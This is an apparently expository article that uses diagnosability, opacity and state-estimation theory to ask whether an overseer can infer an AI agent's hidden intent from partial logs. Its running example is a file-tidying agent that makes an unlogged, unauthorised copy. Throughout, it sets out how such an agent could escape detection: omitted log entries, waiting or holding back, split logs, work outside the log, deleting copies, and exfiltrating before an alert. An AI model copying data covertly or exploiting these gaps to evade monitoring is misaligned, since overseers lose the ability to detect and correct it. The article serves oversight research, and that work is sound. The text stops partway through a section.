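# Opacity, diagnosability and legibility as formal tests of whether an AI agent's intent can be inferred

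## What an overseer can know from partial observations

Diagnosability, opacity and legibility are formal properties of systems that an outside observer sees only in part. A system is diagnosable if the observer learns of every occurrence of a hidden event within a bounded number of steps. It is opaque if the observer can never be certain that a given secret holds. Legibility, which comes from robotics, is how early and how clearly a plan shows its goal. Engineers and computer scientists developed these ideas for heating plants, cryptographic protocols and robots. Someone supervising an AI agent has a similar problem, since they want to know what the agent has done or is trying to do but have only an incomplete log of its actions.

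Control engineers write about faults and eavesdroppers, so using their definitions to test whether anyone can infer an AI agent's intent is an extra step. Some parts of that step are easier to justify than others. The watcher is called an "intruder" in security and an "observer" elsewhere, and "overseer" is used here for both.

### Where the ideas came from

Fault diagnosis came first, and Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, trace it to two visits that began in 1992. Lin spent the summer at Ford, and Kasim Sinnamohideen of Johnson Controls spent the academic year at the University of Michigan. Ford wanted to detect broken components in running cars, and Johnson Controls wanted to do the same in heating and air conditioning systems, both with few sensors. Sinnamohideen argued that for "sharp" faults, such as a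 valve stuck open, a coarse model that jumps between a few states would work better than differential equations. The Michigan group published its definition of diagnosability in 1995, and Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996) followed with a companion paper on heating-system cases, *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*.

Mazaré introduced opacity to computer security about ten years later, in 2004, to analyse cryptographic protocols. Saboori and Hadjicostis restated it in 2007 for the states of an automaton, which brought it into control engineering. In the 2010s roboticists took up the opposite problem, how to make a machine's intent easy to infer. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gave mathematical models of how people infer a goal from a trajectory, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan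 and Srinivasa, 2014) built a model of this kind into the motion planner.

### States, events and runs

A discrete-event system is described by states and by events that move it from one state to another. In the tutorial *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, Yin (2019) writes it as G = (X, Σ, δ, X₀). X is a finite set of states, Σ is a finite set of events, and X₀ is the set of possible starting states. The transition function δ specifies which events can happen in each state and where they lead. A run is one possible sequence of events, and L(G) is the set of all runs. The model includes the order of events but leaves out durations and quantities.

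Suppose an AI agent has the job of tidying a folder. It reads the folder (*r*), moves the files to their places (*m*), and reports that it is done (*d*), repeating that report for as long as anyone cares to watch. The honest run is *r m d d …*. There is also a covert run, in which the agent makes an unauthorised copy of the files (*c*) between reading and moving: *r c m d d …*. Five states are enough:

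- honest: 0 –*r*→ 1 –*m*→ 2, then *d* forever in state 2
- covert: 0 –*r*→ 1 –*c*→ 3 –*m*→ 4, then *d* forever in state 4

The folder looks equally tidy in states 2 and 4, but the model separates them because a copy exists in only one of them. More generally, a modeller can always turn a secret about the sequence of events into a secret about states by splitting the states finely enough, provided a finite automaton can recognise the secret sequences (see Yin's 2026 introductory overview, *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*).

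The endless *d* ensures that the file-tidying agent satisfies two standard assumptions listed in the 2019 tutorial, that the system never gets stuck and that it contains no loop made up only of unobservable events. Without the second, a system could go on acting forever without adding anything to the log, and "within so many steps" would mean little to somebody reading it.

### The log as an observation map

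The observation map, usually written P, determines what the overseer sees of each run. The most common kind is the natural projection, which splits Σ into observable and unobservable events and erases the unobservable ones. If the log omits *c*, then P(*r c m d*) = *r m d*. Two runs *s* and *s′* are observation-equivalent when P(*s*) = P(*s′*), so *r c m d* and *r m d* are observation-equivalent in this example.

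Erasing events is the simplest case. *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a map that replaces each event with a symbol or with nothing, so different events can share a symbol. For example, a log might record both moving and copying as "file operation" (*f*). The honest run would then appear as *r f d d …* and the covert one as *r f f d d …*, and the overseer could tell them apart by counting the *f*s. Yin's overview also covers maps where an event's visibility depends on earlier events or on later ones, and logs whose entries arrive late or out of order.

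The model must also specify whether an unlogged step leaves a gap in the record. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, calls observation synchronous when the overseer receives something at every step, even if it is blank. Under asynchronous observation, a step without visible content leaves no trace. In one of Bollig's examples, the error itself is invisible, but the overseer detects it because a blank appears where a normal run would have shown a symbol. The tidying agent would be detected in the same way. With a blank for every unlogged step, the covert run would read *r*, blank, *m*, and the omission of *c* would hide nothing. The tidying example therefore assumes asynchronous observation, without timestamps precise enough to reveal an unlogged step.

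We can compare four logs of the same agent. Log A omits *c*, and Log B records it. Log C also omits *c*, but it records an alert *q* that the covert run triggers after *m*, as might happen if a storage monitor detected the extra files. Log D omits *c* too, but it records a permission request *k* that the agent must make before copying and never makes in honest runs.

| Log | Covert run as it happens | Honest run in the log | Covert run in the log |
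|---|---|---|---|
| A | *r c m d d …* | *r m d d …* | *r m d d …* |
| B | *r c m d d …* | *r m d d …* | *r c m d d …* |
| C | *r c m q d d …* | *r m d d …* | *r m q d d …* |
| D | *r k c m d d …* | *r m d d …* | *r k m d d …* |

C and D change the system as well as the log, because each adds an event to the covert run and about one state to the model. In all four cases the agent has exactly two complete runs, one honest and one covert.

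### The state estimate

From the log so far, α, the overseer can list every state the system might now be in. This list is the state estimate, X̂(α), and it contains every state that some run *s* with P(*s*) = α can reach. In Log A, the estimate is {0} before anything happens. After *r* it is {1, 3}, because the agent may have only read the folder so far or may already have made the copy. After *r m* it is {2, 4}, and it stays {2, 4} after every further *d*.

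The estimator, which the control literature calls the "observer", is an automaton that tracks which states G could be in. Each of its states is a set of states of G. When a new event appears in the log, the estimator moves every state in the current set along that event, drops those where the event is impossible, and adds any states the system could then reach through unlogged events. For Log A it has three states, {0}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, out of the 31 non-empty sets that five states could form. Larger systems often have much larger estimators. The number of possible sets doubles with each state added to G, so building the whole estimator in advance can take exponential time. Updating a single estimate as events come in is much faster, taking polynomial time per update according to Yin's tutorial.

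The overseer can also use the log to estimate the system's state at other times. The initial-state estimate, X̂₀(α), is the set of states the system could have started from. The delayed estimate, X̂(α | αβ), is the set of states it could have been in when the log read α, given that β followed. In an example from Yin's tutorial, the overseer sees the event *a* twice and concludes that the system is in state 4 or state 6. Then *c* appears (here an ordinary event, not copying). Since *c* cannot happen from state 4, the overseer now knows that the system was in state 6 just before *c*. A prediction is the set of states the system may reach a given number of steps from now.

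### What it means to know

All of these are summaries of one set, the runs that fit the log. This set, P⁻¹(α) ∩ L(G), contains every sequence of events that the system can perform and that would have produced α. The overseer knows a fact when it holds in every run in the set. Bollig writes this as K*ₐ*φ, "*a* knows φ". After *r m* in Log A, the fitting runs are *r m* and *r c m*. The overseer therefore knows that the agent read the folder, which happens in both runs, but not whether it made the copy, which happens only in *r c m*.

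This definition predates its use on logs of this sort. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) applies it to networks of computers, where a processor knows a fact if the fact holds at every point that looks the same to the processor as its current one. The paper requires any notion of knowledge to depend only on what the knower started with and has observed since, and to count only true things as known.

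The definition sets no limit on the overseer's computing power, so an overseer "knows" everything that follows from the log, whether or not anyone has worked it out. This makes negative results strong, because if the overseer does not know about the copy in this sense, no analysis of the same log with the same model will establish it. Positive results are weaker because they only guarantee that the information is there. Even without a log, an overseer knows whatever is true in every run, such as that the tidying agent reads before it moves.

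What an overseer knows also depends on what it remembers. Halpern and Moses distinguish a view made up of the complete history from one made up of only the present local state, where the knower can forget. An overseer who reads Log B from the beginning sees *c* and knows about the copy from then on, but one who keeps only the latest line sees *d* and no longer knows about the copy.

Knowledge here means certainty. An overseer knows a fact only if it holds in every run that fits the observations, including far-fetched ones. If an overseer has excellent evidence that the agent made a copy but cannot rule out one bizarre innocent explanation, this standard treats them the same as an overseer with no idea, so I would not want to run an oversight team on it alone.

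The strict standard has the advantage of being exact. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) shows that formulas built from this knowledge operator and operators for past and future can express both diagnosis and opacity, so a computer can check either property against a model.

Two people who watch the same run can learn different things from it, because what each knows depends on their own observation map. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves among regions joined by bridges and by red and blue checkpoints. A central station has sensors at the bridges and red checkpoints, and an intruder has sensors at the bridges and blue ones. The station sends a message only when it is sure that the robot can receive it. If the robot takes the shortest route, across one bridge, both observers see the crossing and know that the robot can receive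 a message. On a longer route (red, blue, bridge, red), the station again becomes sure. The intruder sees only blue and bridge, which also fits a route that would leave the station in doubt, so the intruder cannot tell whether the station knows. An AI agent reasoning about its overseer's log would face a similar problem, though Cui and colleagues do not discuss that case.

### Three things "intent" can mean

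"Can the overseer infer the agent's intent?" covers at least three questions, and the formalisms treat them separately.

One question is whether the hidden act *c* has already happened. The overseer can answer it from the current estimate if the states record whether the copy was made, as states 3 and 4 do, and can use a delayed estimate to answer it for an earlier moment. Another question is whether the agent is going to perform *c*, which requires prediction. *Secure Your Intention* (Yang and Yin, 2020) uses the word "intention" in this sense, for a system that will visit a secret state at some later step. Log B shows the difference between the two questions. After *r c* the overseer knows that the agent has made the copy, but after *r* alone the overseer could not have known that the agent was about to make it.

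The remaining question is about a goal fixed at the start. The modeller gives the agent two initial states, say 0 for an agent that wants only to tidy and 0′ for one that also wants a copy, and asks for the initial-state estimate. The definition of that estimate mentions only starting states, so treating them as goals is an interpretation, though a fairly natural one. It also covers an agent that starts in 0′ but never finds an opportunity to copy, a case that the other two questions miss. This agent will perform *r m d d …* like any honest agent, so an overseer cannot infer its goal even from a complete log.

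The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) also divides intention into three, in a slightly different way: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. The first is close to the act still to come, and the second to the goal fixed at the start. Intentional action fits the hidden act badly, because *c* is only an event. A copy made on purpose, a copy made by a bug and a copy the agent foresaw as a side effect are all *c*, unless the modeller gives them different events or states. The encyclopedia also discusses "pure" intending, as when someone means to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. Such an intention produces no event to log, so in a discrete-event system it can exist only as part of the state, and the overseer can learn of it only if it eventually affects what the log records.

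### The overseer's model has to be right

Everything so far assumes that the overseer has a correct model of the system. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) list this as their first assumption about the intruder in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, and Yang and Yin also give the intruder full knowledge of the system's structure. The assumption is cautious in security, because a designer who can keep a secret from an intruder with a perfect model can also keep it from one who knows less. But it is optimistic for AI oversight, where the overseer is supposed to succeed and may not have a perfect model.

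A model that omits runs the agent could carry out can make the overseer certain of something false. Suppose the model leaves out *c* because nobody thought the agent had access to a copying tool. After *r m* in Log A, the estimate is then {2}, and the overseer concludes with certainty that there is no copy, which may be false. Halpern and Moses can guarantee that only true things are known because the actual run is always among the runs they consider, but that condition fails here. A model that includes every possible run and some impossible ones cannot produce false certainty, but it can stop the overseer from reaching a conclusion that the log would in fact support. It can also make a system look more opaque than it is, if the innocent run that hides the secret is one the real agent could never carry out.

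An overseer's model of the agent also includes any controls on it. Cui and colleagues (2026) study a supervisor, a controller that disables some events while the system runs. An intruder who knows the supervisor's policy can discard every run that the policy rules out, and so gets a more precise estimate than one who knows only the uncontrolled system. They also study an intermediate case, in which the intruder sees each control decision as the supervisor issues it but does not know the policy. For the tidying agent, a permission layer that blocks all copying would act as the supervisor. After *r m* in Log A, an overseer who knows about the block has the estimate {2}, while one who does not know about it has {2, 4}.

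Bollig sorts systems by how well a model describes them into white-box, where the model matches the implementation, gray-box, where it deliberately leaves some things open, and black-box, where there is no reliable model and only the executions are visible. Even a white-box model takes work to build. Lafortune and colleagues recall that the Michigan group put significant effort into models of a heating system made up of a controller, a valve, a pump, a boiler, a fan and a coil, and wrote in the faulty behaviour of the parts by hand. For black-box systems, Bollig notes, classical runtime monitoring amounts to a model with one state in which any event can happen at any time. An overseer who has only that model and reads *r m* in Log A knows that the agent read and moved files, but not whether it also copied them, how many times, or whether it did so before or after the move.

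## Diagnosability and the guarantee that a hidden goal comes to light

A state estimate describes what an overseer knows at one moment of one run. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work on real files would want a guarantee that covers every run. In a diagnosable system, if the agent ever performs the hidden act, the overseer will know for certain within a fixed number of steps. An engineer with a model of the system can check whether it is diagnosable before running it.

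### The 1995 definition

Sampath and colleagues allowed for several types of fault when they defined the property in 1995. For a single hidden event *f*, Lafortune and colleagues reduce the definition to one line:

An event *f* is diagnosable in a system G if there is a number *n* such that, whenever a run *s* contains *f* and continues with a sequence *t* of at least *n* events, every run of G that produces the same observations as *st* also contains *f*. Formally: (∃*n* ∈ ℕ) (∀*s* ∈ L(G) with *f* in *s*) (∀*t* with *st* ∈ L(G)): if |*t*| ≥ *n*, then every run in P⁻¹(P(*st*)) ∩ L(G) contains *f*.

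Here *s* is a run in which *f* has happened, and *t* is whatever the system does next. The set at the end contains all the runs that fit the log, so the last clause means the overseer knows that *f* has happened. The same *n* has to work for every faulty run and every continuation, so one run that stays ambiguous breaks the property, however rare it is. The delay is counted in events, so it has no fixed length in time.

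Here the hidden event is the unauthorised copy *c*. Log A fails for every *n* because, however many *d*s follow the copy, the log reads *r m d d …*, and the honest run with the same log contains no *c*. Log B passes with *n* = 0 because it records the copy. Log C passes with *n* = 2 because after the copy the agent moves the files, which looks normal, and then triggers the alert *q*, which never appears in an honest run.

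Yin's tutorial orders the quantifiers differently, so each faulty run may have its own *n*. This makes no difference for finite automata, according to *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019). It does matter for labelled Petri nets, models that can count without limit and so can have infinitely many states.

The definition also assumes that the system never stops, but agents' tasks end. Suppose the agent in Log A shuts down after its first *d*. Then no continuation after the copy is longer than two events, so with *n* = 3 there is nothing to test and the agent passes, although the overseer never learns of the copy. Qiu and Kumar (2005), in *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures*, solve this problem by adding a silent loop to every state in which the system would stop. The run then continues after the task ends, as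 it does with the endless *d* in the tidying example, so the definition applies.

### Detection with and without a deadline

The definition can also be written in the logic of knowledge as G(*f* → F K P *f*). G means "at every point of the run", F "now or later", K "the overseer knows", and P "now or earlier" (this P is not the observation map). The formula means that whenever *f* happens, the overseer eventually knows that it has happened. It sets no deadline, but Bollig adds one of *n* steps by replacing F with Xⁿ, "*n* steps later".

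*Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* proves that the formula with a deadline holds exactly when some function of the log can serve as an alarm that is never on during a fault-free run and is always on from *n* steps after a fault. The proof relies on the overseer's complete memory. Once such an overseer knows that something happened, it never loses that knowledge, so the alarm can stay on.

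Bollig uses four small systems to distinguish the possibilities. In each, the overseer sees *p* at every step as long as no error has occurred, and cannot see the error itself.

| System | What the overseer sees if there is an error | When the overseer knows |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | *p* at the error, one more *p*, then *r* forever | 2 steps later |
| S₂ | *p* at the error and forever after | never |
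| S₃ | a blank at the error, then *p* forever | at once |
| S₄ | *p* at the error, any finite number of further *p*s, then *r* forever | eventually, with no fixed limit |

In S₃, a blank step exposes the error, so detecting it depends on synchronous observation. S₄ satisfies only the version of the formula without a deadline. It corresponds to an agent that always eventually reveals its hidden goal but may take arbitrarily long to do so.

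S₄ is possible only because Bollig uses Büchi automata, which can exclude some infinite runs by requiring certain states to recur forever. Here the requirement excludes the run in which the overseer sees *p* forever after the error. In an ordinary finite automaton, a system that can delay *r* for any number of steps can also delay it forever, so the overseer might never detect the error. For ordinary finite automata, then, guaranteeing eventual detection is the same as guaranteeing detection within a fixed number of steps. An overseer who expects a finite-state agent to slip up eventually, but cannot say by when, is assuming that the agent cannot wait forever, which is hard to justify if the agent has a reason to wait.

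Bollig also proves that if one overseer learns of every error within *n* steps, then on an error-free run the same overseer always knows that no error had occurred as of *n* steps earlier. The converse holds for the same *n*. In Log C, the overseer can clear the honest agent at the first *d* after *m*, because an agent that had made a copy would have triggered *q* at that point.

### The diagnoser

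The Michigan group's original test used an automaton called the diagnoser. As Lafortune and colleagues describe it, the engineer first combines the model with a small automaton that records whether *f* has happened, and then builds the estimator of the combined model. Every state in an estimate is labeled faulty or normal. The overseer knows whether the fault has happened if and only if all the labels in the current estimate agree.

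A system can be diagnosable even if the diagnoser can cycle through mixed estimates forever. For example, consider a variation on the tidying agent that reads files repeatedly, may make an unlogged copy after any read, and always triggers an alert as its next event after a copy. The estimate is mixed after every read, because the agent might have just made a copy. An honest agent can keep the overseer in this state forever by reading files and never copying them. The system is still diagnosable, because the alert reveals every actual copy one event later.

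The harmful loops are those that a faulty run can also follow, which Sampath and colleagues called indeterminate cycles. To find them, the engineer must check loops in the diagnoser and then the corresponding loops in the original model.

Sampath later applied the theory at Xerox to a printer's paper feeder. Some of the evidence came from continuous signals, so a separate analysis processed them and passed the result to the discrete model as the reading of a "virtual" sensor with a few possible values. A storage monitor could produce the alert *q* in Log C the same way, by processing the numerical data and passing the model only an event.

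### The twin-plant test

The diagnoser can be exponentially larger than the model. Around 2001, Jiang and colleagues and, independently, Yoo and Lafortune found a way to test diagnosability without building the diagnoser. Diagnosability fails when two runs produce the same log forever and only one of them contains the fault, so the test only has to search for such a pair.

The search uses two identical models of the system, called twins, which start together. Both twins must take each logged event at the same time, but one takes an unlogged event alone while the other stays in its current state. Together they form an automaton whose states are pairs, and every path through it is a pair of observation-equivalent runs. Yin's version of the test looks for a loop in which one twin is normal and the other faulty throughout. The system is diagnosable if there is no such loop. Otherwise, the twins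 can repeat the loop forever and no log will ever distinguish them.

For the tidying agent, write each pair with the honest twin first:

- Log A: (0, 0) –*r*→ (1, 1). The second twin makes the unlogged copy alone, giving (1, 3). Both then make *m*, giving (2, 4), and both can make *d* forever without leaving (2, 4). This is the loop, so the overseer is never certain of the copy.
- Log B: (0, 0) –*r*→ (1, 1). The copy is now a logged event, so neither twin can make it without the other, and *c* leads to (3, 3). A mixed pair never arises, and the delay is 0.
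- Log C: the twins reach (2, 4) as in Log A. The honest twin can now make only *d* and the other only *q*, so they cannot continue together. The path ends without a loop. The honest twin matched one event after the copy and could not match the next, so the delay is 2.

In Log D the twins part even earlier, at the permission request *k*, which is prediction and goes beyond diagnosis.

The test works because there are only finitely many pairs. If an ambiguous stretch is long enough, it must return to a pair it has already visited, and the system can repeat whatever happened in between. For the same reason, under the two standard assumptions, the delay in a diagnosable system cannot exceed the number of normal states multiplied by the number of faulty ones. Log C has three of each, so the limit is 9, and the actual delay is 2.

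A model with 20 states has at most 400 pairs but over a million possible estimates, and a model with 100 states has at most 10,000 pairs but about 10³⁰ estimates. An overseer who has established diagnosability in this way can then run the alarm by updating one estimate at a time, without writing out the exponentially large diagnoser. Checking the property through its knowledge formula is generally much worse. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* shows that model checking for the formula's logic is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can need exponential memory.

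The computation required grows polynomially with the number of states, but a model made of several components can have very many states. Five components with ten states each have up to 100,000 combined states, and the twin construction then has up to ten billion pairs of states.

Zhang (2021), in *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment…*, sums up the complexity results by remarking that it is easy to infer something and hard to conceal something. "Easy" here means that properties such as diagnosability can be verified in polynomial time, and "hard" means that the known methods for verifying opacity take exponential time, not that agents find it hard to hide.

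Zhang also points out that the 2001 and 2002 tests need the two standard assumptions, that the system never gets stuck and that it never runs forever without a logged event. Cassez and Tripakis removed the need for both assumptions in 2008 by recording which twin makes each unlogged move. In one of Zhang's examples, two runs produce the same two log entries. One run then has a fault and repeats an unlogged event forever, while its normal twin stands still. An agent that kept working outside the log after a bad act would fit this pattern, and a test that assumed the pattern never occurs would miss it.

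### When the hidden fact is the goal

A goal fixed before the run is a fact about the starting state. The matching property is initial-state detectability, or I-detectability, which Yin writes as

(∃*n* ∈ ℕ) (∀α ∈ P(L(G)) with |α| ≥ *n*): |X̂₀(α)| = 1.

Every log with at least *n* entries must be consistent with only one starting state. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) describes this as the overseer always being able to determine the initial state after a finite number of observations. The question of whether the initial state can be determined is much older than fault diagnosis. Zhang traces it to Moore's work on finite-state machines in the 1950s and, for systems described by linear differential equations, to Kalman's work in the 1960s.

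An overseer who has identified the starting state can't become uncertain about it again, because new log entries can rule out possible starting states but never restore one. The overseer can still lose track of the current state after identifying it, because the agent may do something that isn't logged.

A modeller can restate the problem as one of diagnosis by giving the agent a single starting state and letting a hidden event *g*, "takes on the covert goal", happen either at the first step or never. If *g* is diagnosable, the overseer learns of every covert goal within a fixed number of steps and, by the result about clearing the innocent, also learns when there is none. *Observability and diagnosability of finite state systems* (2016) likewise treats a form of initial-state observability as a special case of diagnosability. If an agent can pick up a new goal partway through, perhaps from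 an instruction planted in a file, the modeller needs the version with an event, because the starting state no longer determines the agent's goal.

Detecting a goal and detecting a bad act can still have completely different results. If the starting states are 0 (tidy only) and 0′ (tidy and copy), the result depends on whether an agent that starts in 0′ always makes the copy or may hold back.

| Log | Detecting the copy | Detecting the goal, if the covert agent always copies | Detecting the goal, if it may hold back |
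|---|---|---|---|
| A | never | never | no guarantee |
| B | at once | after 2 log entries | no guarantee |
| C | 2 events later | after 3 log entries | no guarantee |

Log B reveals every copy immediately, so no log could be better for diagnosing the act. But if the covert agent may hold back from copying, Log B guarantees nothing about the goal. It also cannot be used to show that an honest agent is honest, because every log from an honest agent could also have come from a covert agent that is still waiting. I-detectability holds only if each goal forces the agent into behaviour that can eventually be told apart in the log from behaviour under the other goals.

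Detectability also has weak forms, which only require that the overseer finds out on some run. Applied to goals, a weak form would hold for Log B even if the covert agent may refrain from copying, since the overseer learns the goal on the runs where the agent does copy. This gives the overseer little assurance, because the agent chooses which run takes place.

Full I-detectability can also be stricter than an overseer needs. An agent may have many possible starting states that share a goal, for example because the folder holds different files each time, and the overseer doesn't need to know which one was real. *On Verification of D-Detectability for Discrete Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2019) studies a relaxed property, D-detectability, which requires the overseer to tell apart only specified pairs of states. It concerns current states, but a modeller can adapt it to goals by attaching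 the starting state to every later state and specifying only the pairs whose goals differ.

They give a polynomial-time test for the strong version, in which the overseer can tell the listed pairs apart permanently after some point on every run. The strong periodic version, in which the overseer only has to be able to do this again and again, has no polynomial-time test unless P = NP, even when the system has just one observable event. If the goal is fixed, the periodic version is unnecessary, because an overseer who is certain of the goal once remains certain, which makes the two versions equivalent.

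Some overseers may settle for a shortlist of candidate goals. Yin mentions K-detectability, which requires the estimate to shrink to at most K states, and the same idea would apply to goals.

### Several overseers with partial views

An agent's actions may leave traces in several logs, each read by a different overseer. A system is codiagnosable if, within a fixed number of steps after any fault, at least one overseer becomes certain from its own observations alone that the fault occurred. This can be a different overseer each time. In the knowledge formula, "the overseer knows" becomes "overseer 1 knows, or overseer 2 knows", and so on.

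*Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* gives an example in which this fails. A device runs a test when it starts. It reports a success on one of two channels and does not report a failure. Two overseers each read a different channel. After a failure, neither sees a report, but each cannot rule out that a success was reported on the other channel, so neither ever learns of the failure. If they shared their observations, they would know that the test had failed, because only a failure leaves both channels without a report.

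With the same device, the overseer who receives the report can always certify success. The symmetry between detecting faults and clearing the innocent therefore fails with more than one overseer, and Bollig gives another example where it fails in the opposite direction. A file-tidying agent could exploit divided logs in a similar way. Suppose the number of files varies from job to job, and one overseer counts reads while another counts writes. They could detect an extra copy only by comparing their counts.

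Qiu and Kumar extend the twin-plant idea to this setting by running one faulty system beside several normal ones, one for each overseer, and matching each normal run to the faulty run only on the events its overseer can see. The test takes polynomial time for a fixed number of overseers, but each additional overseer raises the exponent.

Letting the overseers talk to each other does not always simplify the analysis. Sengupta and Tripakis defined a property for diagnosers that exchange messages in order and without loss. This property is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can check it for every system. Qiu and Kumar report that a stronger property, introduced in 2004 for messages that may take arbitrarily long to arrive, is decidable.

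### Late logs and harm that cannot be undone

All the delays so far are for an overseer who sees each log entry as soon as the agent produces it. If entries can arrive up to five events late, the worst-case delay for Log B rises from 0 to 5 events, even though the log still records every copy.

Wang, Baldi and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations*, define diagnosability to account for observations that arrive late. In their example of an air-heating unit, a sensor reports an abnormal amount of dust, the fan vibrates unusually and then fails, and another sensor then reports a high temperature. Nobody observes the vibration or the failure. The overseer has three steps after the failure to diagnose it.

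If reports can take three steps to arrive, the unit fails the test, because the overseer may have received only the dust reading when the time runs out, and the log can look the same before the fan has failed. If reports take at most two steps, the overseer will also have received at least the high temperature reading by then. No healthy run produces both readings, so the unit passes.

Passing the test may not prevent damage to the heater. The high temperature means that the coil is overheating with no air flow, and Wang and colleagues note that the damage may be irreversible. The overheating happens one step after the fan fails, but the test allows three steps to detect the failure.

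Earlier work had already distinguished detecting a fault within a limit from detecting it in time. *Safe diagnosability for fault-tolerant supervision of discrete-event systems* (2005) introduced a property for detection in time, which Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune later described as a necessary step towards a controller that can respond to faults. Qiu and Kumar extend the property to several overseers. They divide the system's runs into normal, faulty but still tolerable, and unsafe. Their property requires some overseer to become certain of the fault while the run is still tolerable. They prove that this holds exactly when the system is codiagnosable and some overseer already knows of the fault whenever the next event could make the run unsafe.

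In their worked example, a normal run is *a* followed by any number of *b*s, and a faulty run is the hidden fault *f* followed by *a a* and then any number of *b*s. One overseer sees only the *a*s and the other only the *b*s. The first overseer discovers the fault at the second *a*. This diagnosis is too late if the run becomes unsafe at that same event, but in time if the run becomes unsafe only at the following *b*. The system, the observations and the delay are the same in both cases.

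The same applies to Log C. If the danger is that the agent will use its copy next week, a delay of two events is harmless, because somebody can delete the copy before then. If the agent sends the copy to an outside server straight after making it, the alert arrives after the files have gone. An agent that deletes its own copy after using it creates a different timing problem. Lafortune and colleagues discuss faults that appear and are then repaired, where ideally a monitor would detect each occurrence before the repair.

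If making the copy is itself the irreversible harm, a run stops being safe as soon as the copy is made, so the overseer can never know of the copy while the run is still safe. Qiu and Kumar's condition therefore fails for every possible log, including Log B with its delay of 0. The overseer has to prevent the copy or predict it before it is made.

Treating the covert goal as the fault gives the overseer more time, because an agent with that goal is then faulty from its first step and the overseer has until the copy to recognise it. Log B doesn't help, because its only entry before the copy is *r*, which an honest agent also produces. Log D is better, because an overseer who reads the permission request *k* in time can still refuse the request.

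## Opacity and the ways a goal can stay hidden

Someone who wants to protect a secret needs the opposite guarantee from diagnosability. Saboori (2010), in *Verification and Enforcement of State-Based Notions of Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, gives the example of a bank's communication protocol that sends account details in some states and dummy data in others, so that an eavesdropper cannot tell which messages are worth stealing. Such a system is opaque if every secret run has an observation-equivalent run that is not secret. Yin writes the condition as

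(∀*s* ∈ L_sec) (∃*t* ∈ L_non-sec): P(*s*) = P(*t*)

where L_sec contains the secret runs and L_non-sec the others. The run *t* is a cover for *s*, because anyone who reads the log has to allow that the system may have performed *t*.

The tidying agent's secret runs are those that contain the copy *c*. Log A is opaque because *r c* has the cover *r*, *r c m* has the cover *r m*, and so on for as long as the agent runs. Opacity fails in Log B at *r c* and in Log C at *r c m q*, because no honest run produces the same log entries.

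In the logic of knowledge, the condition is G ¬K P *c*, meaning that the overseer never knows, at any point of any run, that the copy has happened. Bollig points out that under this one-sided condition the overseer may still learn that the secret event did not happen. A two-sided version, G ¬(K P *c* ∨ K ¬P *c*), rules out both kinds of knowledge. Bollig recommends it for facts such as health status, where either answer reveals something. The difference also matters for goals. Suppose honest agents sometimes give up their permission to copy files, which the log records, and covert agents never do, but otherwise the two kinds of agent produce the same logs. The covert goal is then opaque in the one-sided sense, but the overseer can tell that any agent that gives up the permission is honest.

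### Which question each kind of opacity answers

The main kinds of opacity differ in which state estimate they protect. Each requires that no log lead to an estimate containing only secret states.

| Kind of opacity | Estimate that must never be entirely secret | What the overseer cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Current-state | X̂(α) | what the agent is doing now |
| Initial-state | X̂₀(α) | which goal the agent started with |
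| K-step | X̂(α \| αβ), for β of at most K log entries | what it was doing up to K entries ago |
| Infinite-step | X̂(α \| αβ), for β of any length | what it was doing at any given earlier moment |

Pre-opacity covers the remaining question, whether the agent is about to do something.

In the tidying example, states 3 and 4 record that a copy exists, and the agent never leaves that pair once it has made one. Current-state opacity therefore also settles whether the overseer can learn that the copy happened at some point in the past. This changes if the agent can clean up after itself. Consider an agent that may make a temporary copy after reading, and must delete it (*x*) before it moves the files:

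- 0 –*r*→ 1 –*m*→ 2, then *d* forever in state 2
- 1 –*c*→ 3 –*x*→ 1

Suppose the log records moving, copying and deleting all as "file operation" (*f*), and the only secret state is state 3, in which the copy exists. After *r f* the estimate is {2, 3}, because the agent has either moved the files or copied them. If the next entry is another *f*, the estimate becomes {1}. The overseer is never sure that a copy currently exists, so the system is current-state opaque. But only *d* can happen in state 2, so after the second *f* the overseer knows that the agent was in state 3 one entry earlier. The system is therefore not 1-step opaque.

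K-step opacity suits secrets that expire, for example because a transaction finishes before anyone can exploit them. When K is 0, it is the same as current-state opacity. A system with *n* states that is opaque for 2ⁿ − 2 steps is opaque for ever, so there is no need to check larger values of K. For the four-state agent above, the limit is 14. *Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2021) also shows how to convert a question about any of these kinds of opacity into a question about any other in polynomial time, so an engineer with a tool for checking one kind can use it for all of them.

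K-step and infinite-step opacity hide when a system was in a secret state, but not necessarily whether it was ever in one. In one of Saboori's examples, a system can take two routes that produce the same two log entries, one passing through a secret state at the beginning and the other at the end. After the second entry, the intruder knows that the system has visited a secret state but not when, so the system still counts as 2-step opaque. Saboori defends the definition with the case of a key generator. Because the generator cycles through all its states, knowing that it has been in a particular one is worthless, but knowing when exposes the key. An overseer who suspects an unauthorised copy, however, mostly wants to know whether one was made. Saboori calls the stricter property, which hides whether a secret state was visited at all, "trajectory-based" opacity, and Bollig's formula G ¬K P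 *c* expresses it with no limit on how far back the secret lies. So even if an agent's behaviour is infinite-step opaque, an overseer may still be able to find out that it misbehaved.

### The subset construction

To check current-state opacity, an engineer uses the subset construction to build the whole estimator in advance, then looks for an estimate that contains only secret states.

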